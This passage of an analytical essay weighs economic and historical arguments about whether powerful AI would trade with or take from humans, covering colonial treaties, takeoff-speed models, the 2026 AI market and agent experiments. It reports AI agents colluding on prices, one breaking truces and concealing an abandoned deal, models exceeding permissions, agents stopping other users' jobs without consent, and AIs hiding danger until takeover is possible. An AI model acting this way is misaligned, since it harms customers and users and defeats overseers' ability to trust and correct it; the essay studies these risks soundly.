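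The timing alone can't prove that the army was responsible, because gold, railways and a growing settler population increased the demand for land in the same decades. In the 1862 law that funded the first transcontinental railway, the US government promised to "extinguish as rapidly as may be" Native titles along the route. Acadia, in what is now eastern Canada, provides better evidence because it had no effective army. French settlers there lived beside the Mi'kmaq around the Bay of Fundy for more than a century without violence between them. Candela and Geloso attribute the peace partly to the weakness of the state, because anyone who wanted a fight had to bear the cost themselves. In nearby Quebec, a musket cost between 7% and 32% of an average person's yearly income. France helped Quebec by sending 1,200 soldiers in 1665, when the colony had 3,215 people, and they campaigned against the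 Mohawks.

Acadia supports the idea that people fight less when they pay for their own wars. But neither the Acadians nor the Mi'kmaq had overwhelming strength, so their peace is weak evidence of what a much stronger party would do. A century of good relations with the Mi'kmaq did not protect the Acadians from stronger British forces, which deported most of them in 1755 and ended the peace.

### What the treaties took

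Counting treaties as trade makes the early period look better for Native nations than it was, because the United States acquired much of its land while treaties still outnumbered battles. Carlos and colleagues tracked when Native nations first gave up land in each of 1,855 present-day counties.

| Decade | Counties where nations had given up some land by the decade's end | Average settlers per square mile at its start |
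|---|---|---|
| 1790s | 3% | 0.1 |
| 1810s | 34% | 1.0 |
| 1830s | 65% | 3.9 |
| 1850s | 76% | 10.2 |
| 1860s | 92% | 15.7 |

Even a few settlers in a neighbouring county made a Native nation more likely to give up land. The language of the agreements became harsher over the century, with fewer words such as "friendship" and more such as "relinquish", even though growing demand should have brought sellers better terms. Wood (1992) found in *The elasticity of force* that the government used its military superiority to push down the price of Native land. This fits the bargaining model, in which a peaceful deal gives the weaker side little more than it could expect from a war.

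Some treaties were hardly agreements. In 1835 a group of Cherokee who were willing to leave Georgia signed a treaty giving up the nation's land there. The Cherokee nation objected that the treaty was invalid, but the army marched the remaining people west on what became known as the Trail of Tears. The army had not yet undergone its great expansion, so seizure didn't depend on that expansion. Being productive didn't save the Cherokee either. They grew more than they needed to live on, but settlers wanted their farmland, and prospectors had found gold on it.

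Governments also failed to keep their promises. In 1851 more than 100 nations in California signed treaties in which they gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost the land without payment. One of California's senators argued that miners would enter the reservations as soon as digging there became profitable, and that the whole army couldn't expel them. A model with two players leaves out this kind of commitment problem. Even a government that wanted to keep its word might be unable to control its own citizens, and an AI that made a bargain with humans might be unable to commit other AIs to it.

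American history is also a hard case for the idea that AIs would respect human property to protect their own. Carlos and colleagues argue that settlers' property rights grew stronger as those of Native nations grew weaker. Much of this change came through the courts. In 1823 the Supreme Court held that Native nations could occupy their land but did not have full sovereignty over it. Because the law treated Native land as a separate category, settlers could rely on their own titles, and few had reason to fear that their land would one day be treated the same way. This counts against Barnett's comparison with pensioners, though less against Assadi's argument about AIs that expect to become obsolete.

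### Villages that traded with bandits

West central Africa in the later nineteenth century is a better example for the economists. Villages there produced ivory, beeswax and wild rubber, which armed caravans collected for export. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, often enough to overpower a village, and the traders were the villages' only source of guns. Yet by the end of the century, Angola was exporting nearly $4 million a year in lawful goods from remote inland producers.

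Thompson modelled one case on the villagers Leeson describes, and Leeson relies on reports by about 20 European travellers. The villagers left the rubber in the forest until traders had paid for it, and then took months or years to deliver it. They asked for payment in things they could use up quickly, such as alcohol and tobacco, so that a caravan could not take its payment back. Traders who were owed rubber also had a reason to keep the villagers alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

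Villages that kept slaves or cattle could not hide their wealth this way, so they charged caravans for permission to trade. Suppose a caravan gains 100 from trading and 70 from plunder. It will pay up to 30 for permission. If a raid costs a village 100 and one caravan in five is a raider, the other four can cover the loss by paying 25 each. If one in four is a raider, the other three would have to pay about 33 each, which is more than the 30 they are willing to pay. The payments can therefore compensate a village for raids only if raids are infrequent.

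According to Leeson, travellers rarely mentioned selling on credit in the first half of the nineteenth century, but it was everywhere in this trade in the second half. Traders had earlier wanted slaves, and villages could not protect people from seizure by selling on credit. Credit spread after Portugal banned the slave trade in Angola in 1836 and demand moved to ivory, rubber and wax. Leeson's evidence covers roughly the last 50 years before colonial rule.

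Whatley and Gillezeau estimate that the slave trade took 10.1 million people from the coasts of West and West Central Africa between 1701 and 1850, from a region with about 28 million inhabitants in 1700. Leeson shows that weak people can sometimes make trade more profitable than robbery without a government to protect them. But this worked only for goods, such as forest rubber, that caravans strong enough to rob them could not easily collect themselves. An AI with its own machines could collect the rubber itself.

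### Whether horses ever traded

Horses are a common example of workers whom machines made redundant. According to Our World in Data, the world has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, before motor vehicles were common, and Europe has about 90% fewer. Horses can pull carts as well today as they could then, but they need food and pasture, and once engines could do the same work for less, most owners had no economic reason to breed more.

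*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* uses horses to show that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone's survival. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that the theorem never applied to horses. The theorem compares trading with living on one's own, so it requires parties who own themselves and can refuse a bad deal, and horses couldn't refuse. The post imagines a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and decides what everyone there must make. He would still give each country the work it was relatively best at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted for them.

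One could instead treat a horse as a worker whose wage is its keep, in which case its wage fell below subsistence. The horse loses on either view, but the comparison with humans depends heavily on ownership. If horses had owned their pastures and could have defended them, they could have gone on grazing after cars ended their work. Humans do own property, so the fate of horses is a poor guide to what would happen if people lost only their jobs, though a better one to what could happen if they also lost their property.

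### Carvalho's colonial comparison

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) uses colonial history to question whether people would keep the abilities they now have. He describes an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which AI concentrates wealth, destroys democratic institutions and makes human productivity collapse. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to Indigenous societies. Colonisers took land and children and attacked religious rituals, hunting, fishing and political institutions. Many communities could no longer live as they had before and struggled to join the new economy.

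Arguments from comparative advantage usually assume that people's skills stay the same while AI improves. Carvalho thinks those skills could decline. Suppose an AI programs better than 85% of people. Students who see this may decide not to learn programming, so the same AI might outperform 95% of the next generation without improving. Companies would then use more AI, and young people would have fewer skilled colleagues to learn from. People who lost skills would also have less to withhold from an AI in a dispute.

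Carvalho acknowledges that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support and software development, and that Go players improved by studying the program that had beaten the world's best. The colonial comparison also has a weakness, because colonisers destroyed ways of life by force, while people who stopped learning to program would still have their families, land and schools. The comparison is more convincing for a future in which somebody has already taken those away.

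Carvalho expects other people, more than AI, to do this. He calls losing control of AI a genuine concern but says it isn't his subject, and describes the pressing problem as "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI". He argues that throughout history elites have needed workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to support public education and health. If AI and robots replaced the workers and soldiers, elites would lose that reason and might let everyone else die. Thompson's ruling AI has the same incentive when machines can make better use of the land, but Carvalho's scenario doesn't require a misaligned AI. Colonial history fits Carvalho's worry better than it fits a rogue AI, because both sides were human.

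### What the stronger side wanted

In these cases, whether the stronger side traded or took depended heavily on what it wanted. Caravans usually traded for ivory, but they raided for slaves. Americans removed Native people from land they wanted to farm, but fought much less when they only wanted to cross it. Christianity Today's *Don't Circle the Wagons* reports that Native Americans killed 362 emigrants on the overland trails between 1840 and 1860, about 18 a year, and that whites killed 426 Native Americans. Carlos and colleagues report that in Michigan, where settlers had less use for the land, only 651 of about 8,000 Native people moved west when officials encouraged them to go.

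These few well-known cases can't establish how likely an AI would be to seize anything, but they do show that trade between very unequal parties can continue for decades and can stop when the stronger side's needs change. An AI that needed skilled people would be more like the ivory traders, while one that wanted land and energy would be more like the settlers. Many conquerors needed the labour of the people they conquered. That need often led to slavery, but it also gave them a reason to keep people alive, which an AI with capable robots might not have.

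Settlers bargained at first partly because they were few. Their number grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, doubling about every 25 years. Computing power is growing far faster, so AIs could stop needing to bargain much sooner.

Belonging to the same species helped the conquered in some ways. Native Americans could use the settlers' weapons, argue in their courts and buy land at their auctions. Some Michigan communities kept a home by buying land this way with money saved from treaty payments. Humans might be unable to use an advanced AI's methods even if they understood them. Settlers also had some interest in keeping the land fit for humans because they needed breathable air and farmland, which an AI would not need.

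No Native nation could decide how many settlers would arrive or what those settlers would want, whereas people today still build the chips, choose how to train the AIs and decide how many to run. People can therefore try to prevent a dangerous imbalance before it appears.

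## How large a lead one AI could gain, and what the present market shows

Rival AIs can restrain one another only while none is stronger than the rest combined. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough to end this restraint a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". An AI with such an advantage could overcome every government, company and other AI, so fear of rivals would give it no reason to leave humans alone.

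Having the best weapon isn't always enough to dominate the world. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. One reader of Grace's summary thought the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities wouldn't have crippled it. The opponents matter as much as the technology, and according to the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

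Grace also points out that AIs could together be far more capable than humanity without any one of them having a decisive advantage. If different people control different copies of an AI, no single actor controls the copies' combined ability.

### Why Hanson thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely

Hanson has long argued against "foom", a scenario in which one AI finds a much faster way to improve itself and soon outgrows everyone else. In 2023 he put its probability at much less than 1%. The discovery would have to be abrupt, improve a very wide range of abilities, and stay secret within one project for a long time. Hanson thinks each of these is rare in the history of technology, and that all three together are much rarer. The AI would also have to become an agent with goals of its own, those goals would have to change radically as it grew, and owners who test it heavily would have to miss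 the change.

Suppose an advance has a 10% chance of being abrupt, a 10% chance of being broad and a 10% chance of staying secret. If these are independent, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. But one reader objected that an AI able to improve itself would probably progress both abruptly and broadly. If the chance of an abrupt advance stayed at 10%, but an abrupt advance had a 50% chance of being broad, and one that was both had a 50% chance of staying secret, the chance of all three would be 2.5%, or 25 times as high. These numbers are only illustrations, but the comparison shows how much Hanson's estimate depends on treating the conditions as independent.

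Some of his conditions are also stricter than a takeover requires. An AI's goals don't have to change if its makers gave it the wrong ones at the start, and an advance doesn't have to stay secret for long if its owner, or the AI itself, can use it before anyone copies it.

Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, gives an economic reason to agree with Hanson. Small groups usually sell or lease a new technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. A group that kept its technology to itself would have to do more research than everyone else combined. He calculated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

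That multiple depends on the size of the team. A company that spends $100 billion a year, as some technology companies now do, would need only a 100-fold jump to reach the same level. A critic added that a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave his billion-dollar team smaller than those armies. He also thought a government was more likely to confiscate a very productive company's assets than the company was to start stealing from everyone else. A government can confiscate those assets only if it notices the company's success in time.

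### Yudkowsky's case for rising returns

The opposing argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further improvement each improvement would make possible. He asked researchers to formalize these returns and test them against history ten years before Cowen asked for a model.

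He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In physics, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Suppose an AI's first improvement to itself is worth 10 units. If each improvement makes possible another half its size, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each makes possible another that is 10% larger, the fiftieth alone is worth more than 1,000.

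Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, so self-improvement soon stops being worthwhile.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. Growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of it. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
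- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and one AI improves itself very quickly.

To support the last of these, he argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so better minds don't seem to get exponentially harder to produce. People invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to add hardware and improve its own software, so it should grow faster than human societies have.

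The argument about reinvestment is better than the one from evolution. The evolutionary evidence comes from a single line of descent, and Yudkowsky calls his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also can't show how many easy improvements remain for AIs that thousands of engineers have already worked on.

The reactor also shows that the speed of growth depends on more than *k*. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because growth depended on a small fraction of neutrons that came out late. If the neutrons that came out at once had been enough to give the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that can gain a lot by rewriting its software is like the faster reactor, while one that needs new chip factories for each improvement has to wait for people or machines to build them. So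 a sudden takeover requires large gains from software and from computers that already exist.

### How a short delay becomes a large gap

One AI could gain a large lead even without a sudden jump in capability. If a rival is *L* months behind and capability doubles every *D* months, the rival has 2^(−*L*/*D*) of the leader's capability. The table shows this fraction for a rival six months behind.

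| Time for capability to double | Rival's level compared with the leader's |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 98% |
| 1 year | 71% |
| 6 months | 1/2 |
| 2 months | 1/8 |
| 1 month | 1/64 |

The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting a transition within the next few centuries, lasting about a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. If it doubled every three months, a rival six months behind would be at a quarter of the leader's level. Change that is gradual in Hanson's sense could therefore still produce large gaps between rivals.

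In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) makes this case against people who expect AI to spread as the Industrial Revolution did, with many projects close behind the leader. They also expect weaker projects to form coalitions against the strongest one. Kokotajlo calls his reply an argument by historical analogy, and at best one argument among many.

Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology was decisive against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, even though Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. If AI made military research 30 times as fast, a country one year behind would lack advances that take 30 years at today's pace. But that would be a lead in designs, whereas the winning side in 1991 had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. AI may not speed up factories and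 field tests as much as research.

The table assumes that the rival stays six months behind as progress speeds up. The delay may get shorter if the rival's own AI speeds up its research too. A rival that is always one doubling behind stays at half the leader's level, whether a doubling takes six months or one month. Faster research might shorten the time it takes to copy an idea, but it might not shorten the time it takes to get a permit for a data centre or to realise what the leader has done.

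Bostrom thought even a close follower could end up far behind. According to Grace, the leader in the historical cases he considered was usually a few months to a few years ahead. Suppose the leader's capability takes eight months to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival one month behind has half the leader's capability at month 15, but only about a fifth three weeks later. Such growth can't last long, since it implies infinite capability by month 16, but even a short period of it could be decisive.

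### The market in late 2026

A lead can also grow through ordinary business if the company with the best AI earns the most and spends the money on building a better one. *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses its title to mean a lead that compounds this way until followers can no longer restore the balance. The 2026 AI market gives some evidence on whether leads have been growing or shrinking.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. In November 2026, Anthropic's model was first with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62, five points more than the earlier GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's best model was third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google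 continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Meta's Muse Wonder was much further behind, with 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

The top position changed hands several times during the year:

| Date in 2026 | Company in first place | Lead over the next company |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI | 1 point |
| June | Anthropic | nearly 5 points |
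| 27 October | Anthropic | 1 point |
| 28 October | Google | 1 point |
| Late November | Anthropic | about 3 points |

In January, three companies scored within two points of each other (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*). Anthropic had a larger lead in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but it didn't last. Google caught up with OpenAI's best model at the end of September with Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 23 points more than Google's previous model of that class. Google had not released a model above its cheaper Flash series for more than seven months (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google then took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, and OpenAI passed that score about three weeks later. A rival three weeks behind is still at about 60% of the leader's level even if capability doubles every month.

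This supports Hanson's expectation in Quillette that the best AIs will have "many similarly able competitors", at least for the top three companies. Different companies also lead in different tasks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests, and five other models, including a fuller version of Meta's Muse Wonder, shared the rest. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance.

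Falling costs also help followers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test had fallen from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. So a company with a small budget can soon afford abilities that only the leaders had before. But the leaders benefit too, because they can run many more copies of their AIs for the same money.

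Only three companies are at the top, and they are well ahead of the rest. Open-weight models are even further behind. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. These models matter for the economists' argument because no single company can withdraw them. The best ones available in October scored 32, 26 points behind the leader. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 46, but its developer had not yet released the weights.

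Scores like these are a poor measure of power. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, the gap between the leader and the best model it classed as open-weight grew from 3 points to 12, although the models had not changed. A score of 65 also doesn't mean a model is 5% more capable than one with 62. A small difference in points could reflect a large difference in what an AI can do in a conflict, or none.

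Public rankings also leave out the leading companies' private models, which are stronger than the ones they sell. Even some ranked models were hard to get. Google at first gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and in mid-June Anthropic's top-ranked Claude Fable 5 was unavailable. Google's 23-point jump shows that a follower can catch up quickly, but also how much progress a company can make before outsiders can measure it.

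### What buyers can see

In his 2023 post, Cowen expected users to spread the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Hanson made a similar point in Quillette, writing that makers and customers "roughly" choose an AI's values and see the results in its everyday behaviour. Such selection works best for things customers can check, such as price, speed and the quality of a finished report.

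Buyers can even look up some faults before choosing an AI. When GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't know the answer to a factual question, it guesses 59% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis. Meta's cheap Muse Ember does so only 17.4% of the time, but it achieves this low rate by declining to answer 64% of the questions. Someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may prefer the AI that answers more often, and users would then spread the less honest AI because it pleases them more.

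Other faults are harder to see. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI tested whether an AI would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This gives Hanson some support, because an embarrassing failure led the company to look for the fault and advertise an improvement. But someone who used GPT-5.6 Sol for letters and spreadsheets would probably never have noticed the fault, so customers who want to avoid it have to rely on the seller's test.

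Rare faults are even harder to detect. If an AI does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a customer who gives it a thousand tasks has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it happen. A maker that runs a billion tasks can expect a thousand cases, so it is much more likely to find the fault. Neither will find it in ordinary use if the AI behaves well until it has a real chance of taking over. Customers then can't pick the safer product, because the dangerous one has behaved the same way so far.

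Readers of *Linkpost what are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023* disagreed about whether developers choose AIs' values even roughly. One thought current methods couldn't do this at all. Another replied that GPT-4 behaved much better after training than the raw model had, which suggested that people had roughly chosen its values. Training clearly changes the behaviour people see, but it remains uncertain how an AI would act in situations nobody has been able to test, including a takeover attempt.

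Hanson also relies on makers and customers bearing most of the losses from their mistakes. That gives them a good reason to prevent mistakes after which someone can still sue them or take their business elsewhere, but it does little to prevent a mistake that would leave nobody able to do either.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI making AI research faster, and companies have started to measure whether it does. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, DeepMind's measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

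Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The October finding is better evidence because it is based on measurements. But those measurements can't rule out a change since then, and DeepMind released more models in the weeks between the two statements.

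Anthropic's figures show how quickly the division of work can change. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact percentage may be off.

AI can do a large part of research work without making research much faster. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

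| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Speed of research compared with before |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

DeepMind's steady progress is therefore consistent with rapid growth in the work that AI does. Automating the first quarter of the work speeds up research only a little. Most of the speed-up comes when AI takes over the last of the work, and it might never come if that work is hard to shorten. If experiments that have to wait for computing power take up 20% of the time, and AI can't shorten them, research can go at most five times as fast, however capable the AI becomes.

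The same arithmetic explains why companies with similar products today could later differ widely. They now depend on human researchers of similar ability, who read the same papers and sometimes move between companies. Once AI does most of the research, each company's progress depends much more on the quality of its own AI. Suppose one company has automated 99% of its research and another 90%. In three months the first makes 25 years' progress at the old pace, and the second makes two and a half, even though their products could have looked almost the same at the start. In practice, a shortage of computing power would probably make this gap much smaller.

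Selling AI spreads its benefits, and Christiano expects owners of a new technology to sell it for that reason. But a customer who pays to use an AI doesn't learn how to build it, and the seller can spend the income on its next model. A company could also keep its best AI for its own research if it decided that this was worth more than selling it. The company could then pull ahead without any change in the public rankings, and its rivals would have nothing new to buy or study.

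## Experiments with AI agents in markets, negotiations and simulated crises

Most models in the dispute about AI takeover describe agents that know what they want and choose the best way to get it. Researchers have begun to test how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, behave when they compete, share resources or fight. Nearly all of these agents are large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

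In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give reasons for and against expecting economic theory to fit AI agents. Developers build AI by optimising it towards an objective, and economists also model behaviour as optimisation. Several experiments found that language models choose among gambles much as textbook economic agents do. But developers can't be sure what objective the training produced, and other researchers question whether language models have stable preferences at all. In a 2024 test of strategic reasoning, the best model scored only 33% better than guessing. That score is out of date, but the doubt about objectives remains, because a more capable AI can pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

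Hadfield and Koh also warn that small differences between humans and AIs can grow when agents respond to each other. In Goldstein's game of limited and total war, for example, a side holds back only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same. If AIs put that chance at 49% where humans would put it at 51%, a limited war becomes a total one.

### Sellers that avoid price wars

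The best-known market experiment is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 each set prices for one of two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents couldn't send each other messages. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

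Each unit cost 1 to produce. If both firms charged 1.47, neither could have earned more in a single round by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. When the instructions stressed profit, the two agents together earned nearly as much as the monopolist would have. When the agents were told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still averaged 1.69 by the end.

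To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to points in the finished runs and replaced an agent's written plan. A warning to avoid price wars raised the agent's price by 0.039 on average, while a plan to undercut the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, but weakly. Even with the instructions that stressed profit, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other tended to cut its own by only about 1 cent in the next round.

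Such a mild response may not deter a determined rival. When Fish and colleagues paired the two kinds of agent, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than the other. The high prices seem to depend partly on neither agent pushing hard for an advantage.

In theory, agents that care less about the future should find it harder to keep prices high, because a quick gain from undercutting matters more to them than a later price war. Fish and colleagues told some agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. These agents' average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 for agents not told this, and their plans mentioned price wars more often. The researchers didn't tell the agents how impatient to be, so this isn't a clean test of the theory. But it suggests that people can't set an AI's discount factor, the weight it gives to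 future payoffs, just by instructing it. Many predictions about AI restraint depend on that factor.

Fish and colleagues found a similar result when they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4. GPT-5.2 charged 1.79 on average and captured about 43% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents running firms divided up the market between them when they chose how much of several goods to sell.

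These results support the economists' expectation, based on bargaining theory, that agents will avoid a fight that would hurt them both. But the agents did so at customers' expense, which weakens the expectation that rivalry between AIs with different owners will do much to protect third parties.

### Cartels that fall apart

Agents that can talk to each other can also make explicit deals. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model manages stock and prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location.

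In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed as sellers. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, all three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Each seller is tempted to undercut the others. Suppose 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller earns 65 cents on 30 bottles, or $19.50. A seller who charges a cent less earns 64 cents on all 90, or $57.60, until the others react.

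Opus 5 was even less reliable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar schemes. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi's competitors undercut its prices. Opus 5 also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing.

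These broken truces fit the models in which AIs can't make binding promises. The agents had no court to enforce a cartel, and they couldn't check each other's code, as they would need to for program equilibrium. Their distrust helped customers by lowering prices. Distrust would also help humans if AIs had to trust each other to carry out a plot, but much less if AIs found a better way to commit themselves.

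Willingness to collude also varied between models released within weeks of each other. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 rejected a deal to raise prices, calling it risky and probably against the rules. It seemed to refuse because it expected a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics. Yet Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, found that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to start price collusion. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

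Hanson's case for lawful capitalism relies on deterrence, and Opus 4.8's behaviour fits it well. But an agent that avoids collusion only because it expects a penalty has no reason to avoid it when it expects no penalty. Andon Labs also told the models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, so the results may be better evidence of how AIs follow ruthless orders than of what they would do with milder ones.

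People may want to tell their agents to bargain ruthlessly, though. Hadfield and Koh point out that a person often does better by sending a negotiator who is less eager to reach a deal, and that people can choose an AI negotiator's preferences quite freely. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a machine and its owner would accept 60. If the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than 75 and the owner's agent refuses to take less than 85, the sale fails and the two people lose a combined gain of 40, even though any price between 60 and 100 would have benefited them both.

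In Hadfield and Koh's survey, one set of bargaining experiments found that language models negotiated much as standard theory predicts, while another found that some models could get much better deals than others. People with weaker agents could therefore get worse terms even if every deal was voluntary.

### One agent for each user

Agents can also do badly when they have no reason to be ruthless. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent. The experiments used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, in 77 scenarios across four settings. Something was scarce in every scenario, so the agents couldn't give everyone everything.

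In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, patients with urgent problems called a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit each one in. In the third, four programmers each wanted a fix added to shared software before a deadline. The table shows the results for Opus 5 when the agents in a team could send each other messages.

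| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Software release | Value of corrections added, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |

In the fourth setting, groups used personal assistants to order food or book a place to stay. One user made a special request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

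Economists don't expect a group to always do best when its members pursue separate goals, but many of these failures had little to do with selfishness. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often knew that a patient was urgent but booked a later day. Messaging didn't reliably help either. Opus 5's clinic teams did better without it, when their agents relied on shared notes and the calendar.

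When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent's. Clear, simple rules can therefore make separate agents work well together. But these agents had no reason to break the rules, so the improvement is weak evidence that rules would restrain an AI that gained by breaking them.

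Agents could also harm each other through the computing budget, because any agent could stop another user's job to free up capacity. On average, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did.

Runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the jobs that agents stopped were less important. The users whose jobs were stopped were still worse off. Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle economy can likewise be efficient even though the strong take from the weak.

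### Copies that share a goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI avoids these problems when it works with copies of itself. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each team, one copy acted as project manager and eight others as programmers, all working towards the same goals. The study compared these teams with a single copy that did the whole job.

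One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and sending the other 73 patients home at $500 each comes to $1,445 per patient.

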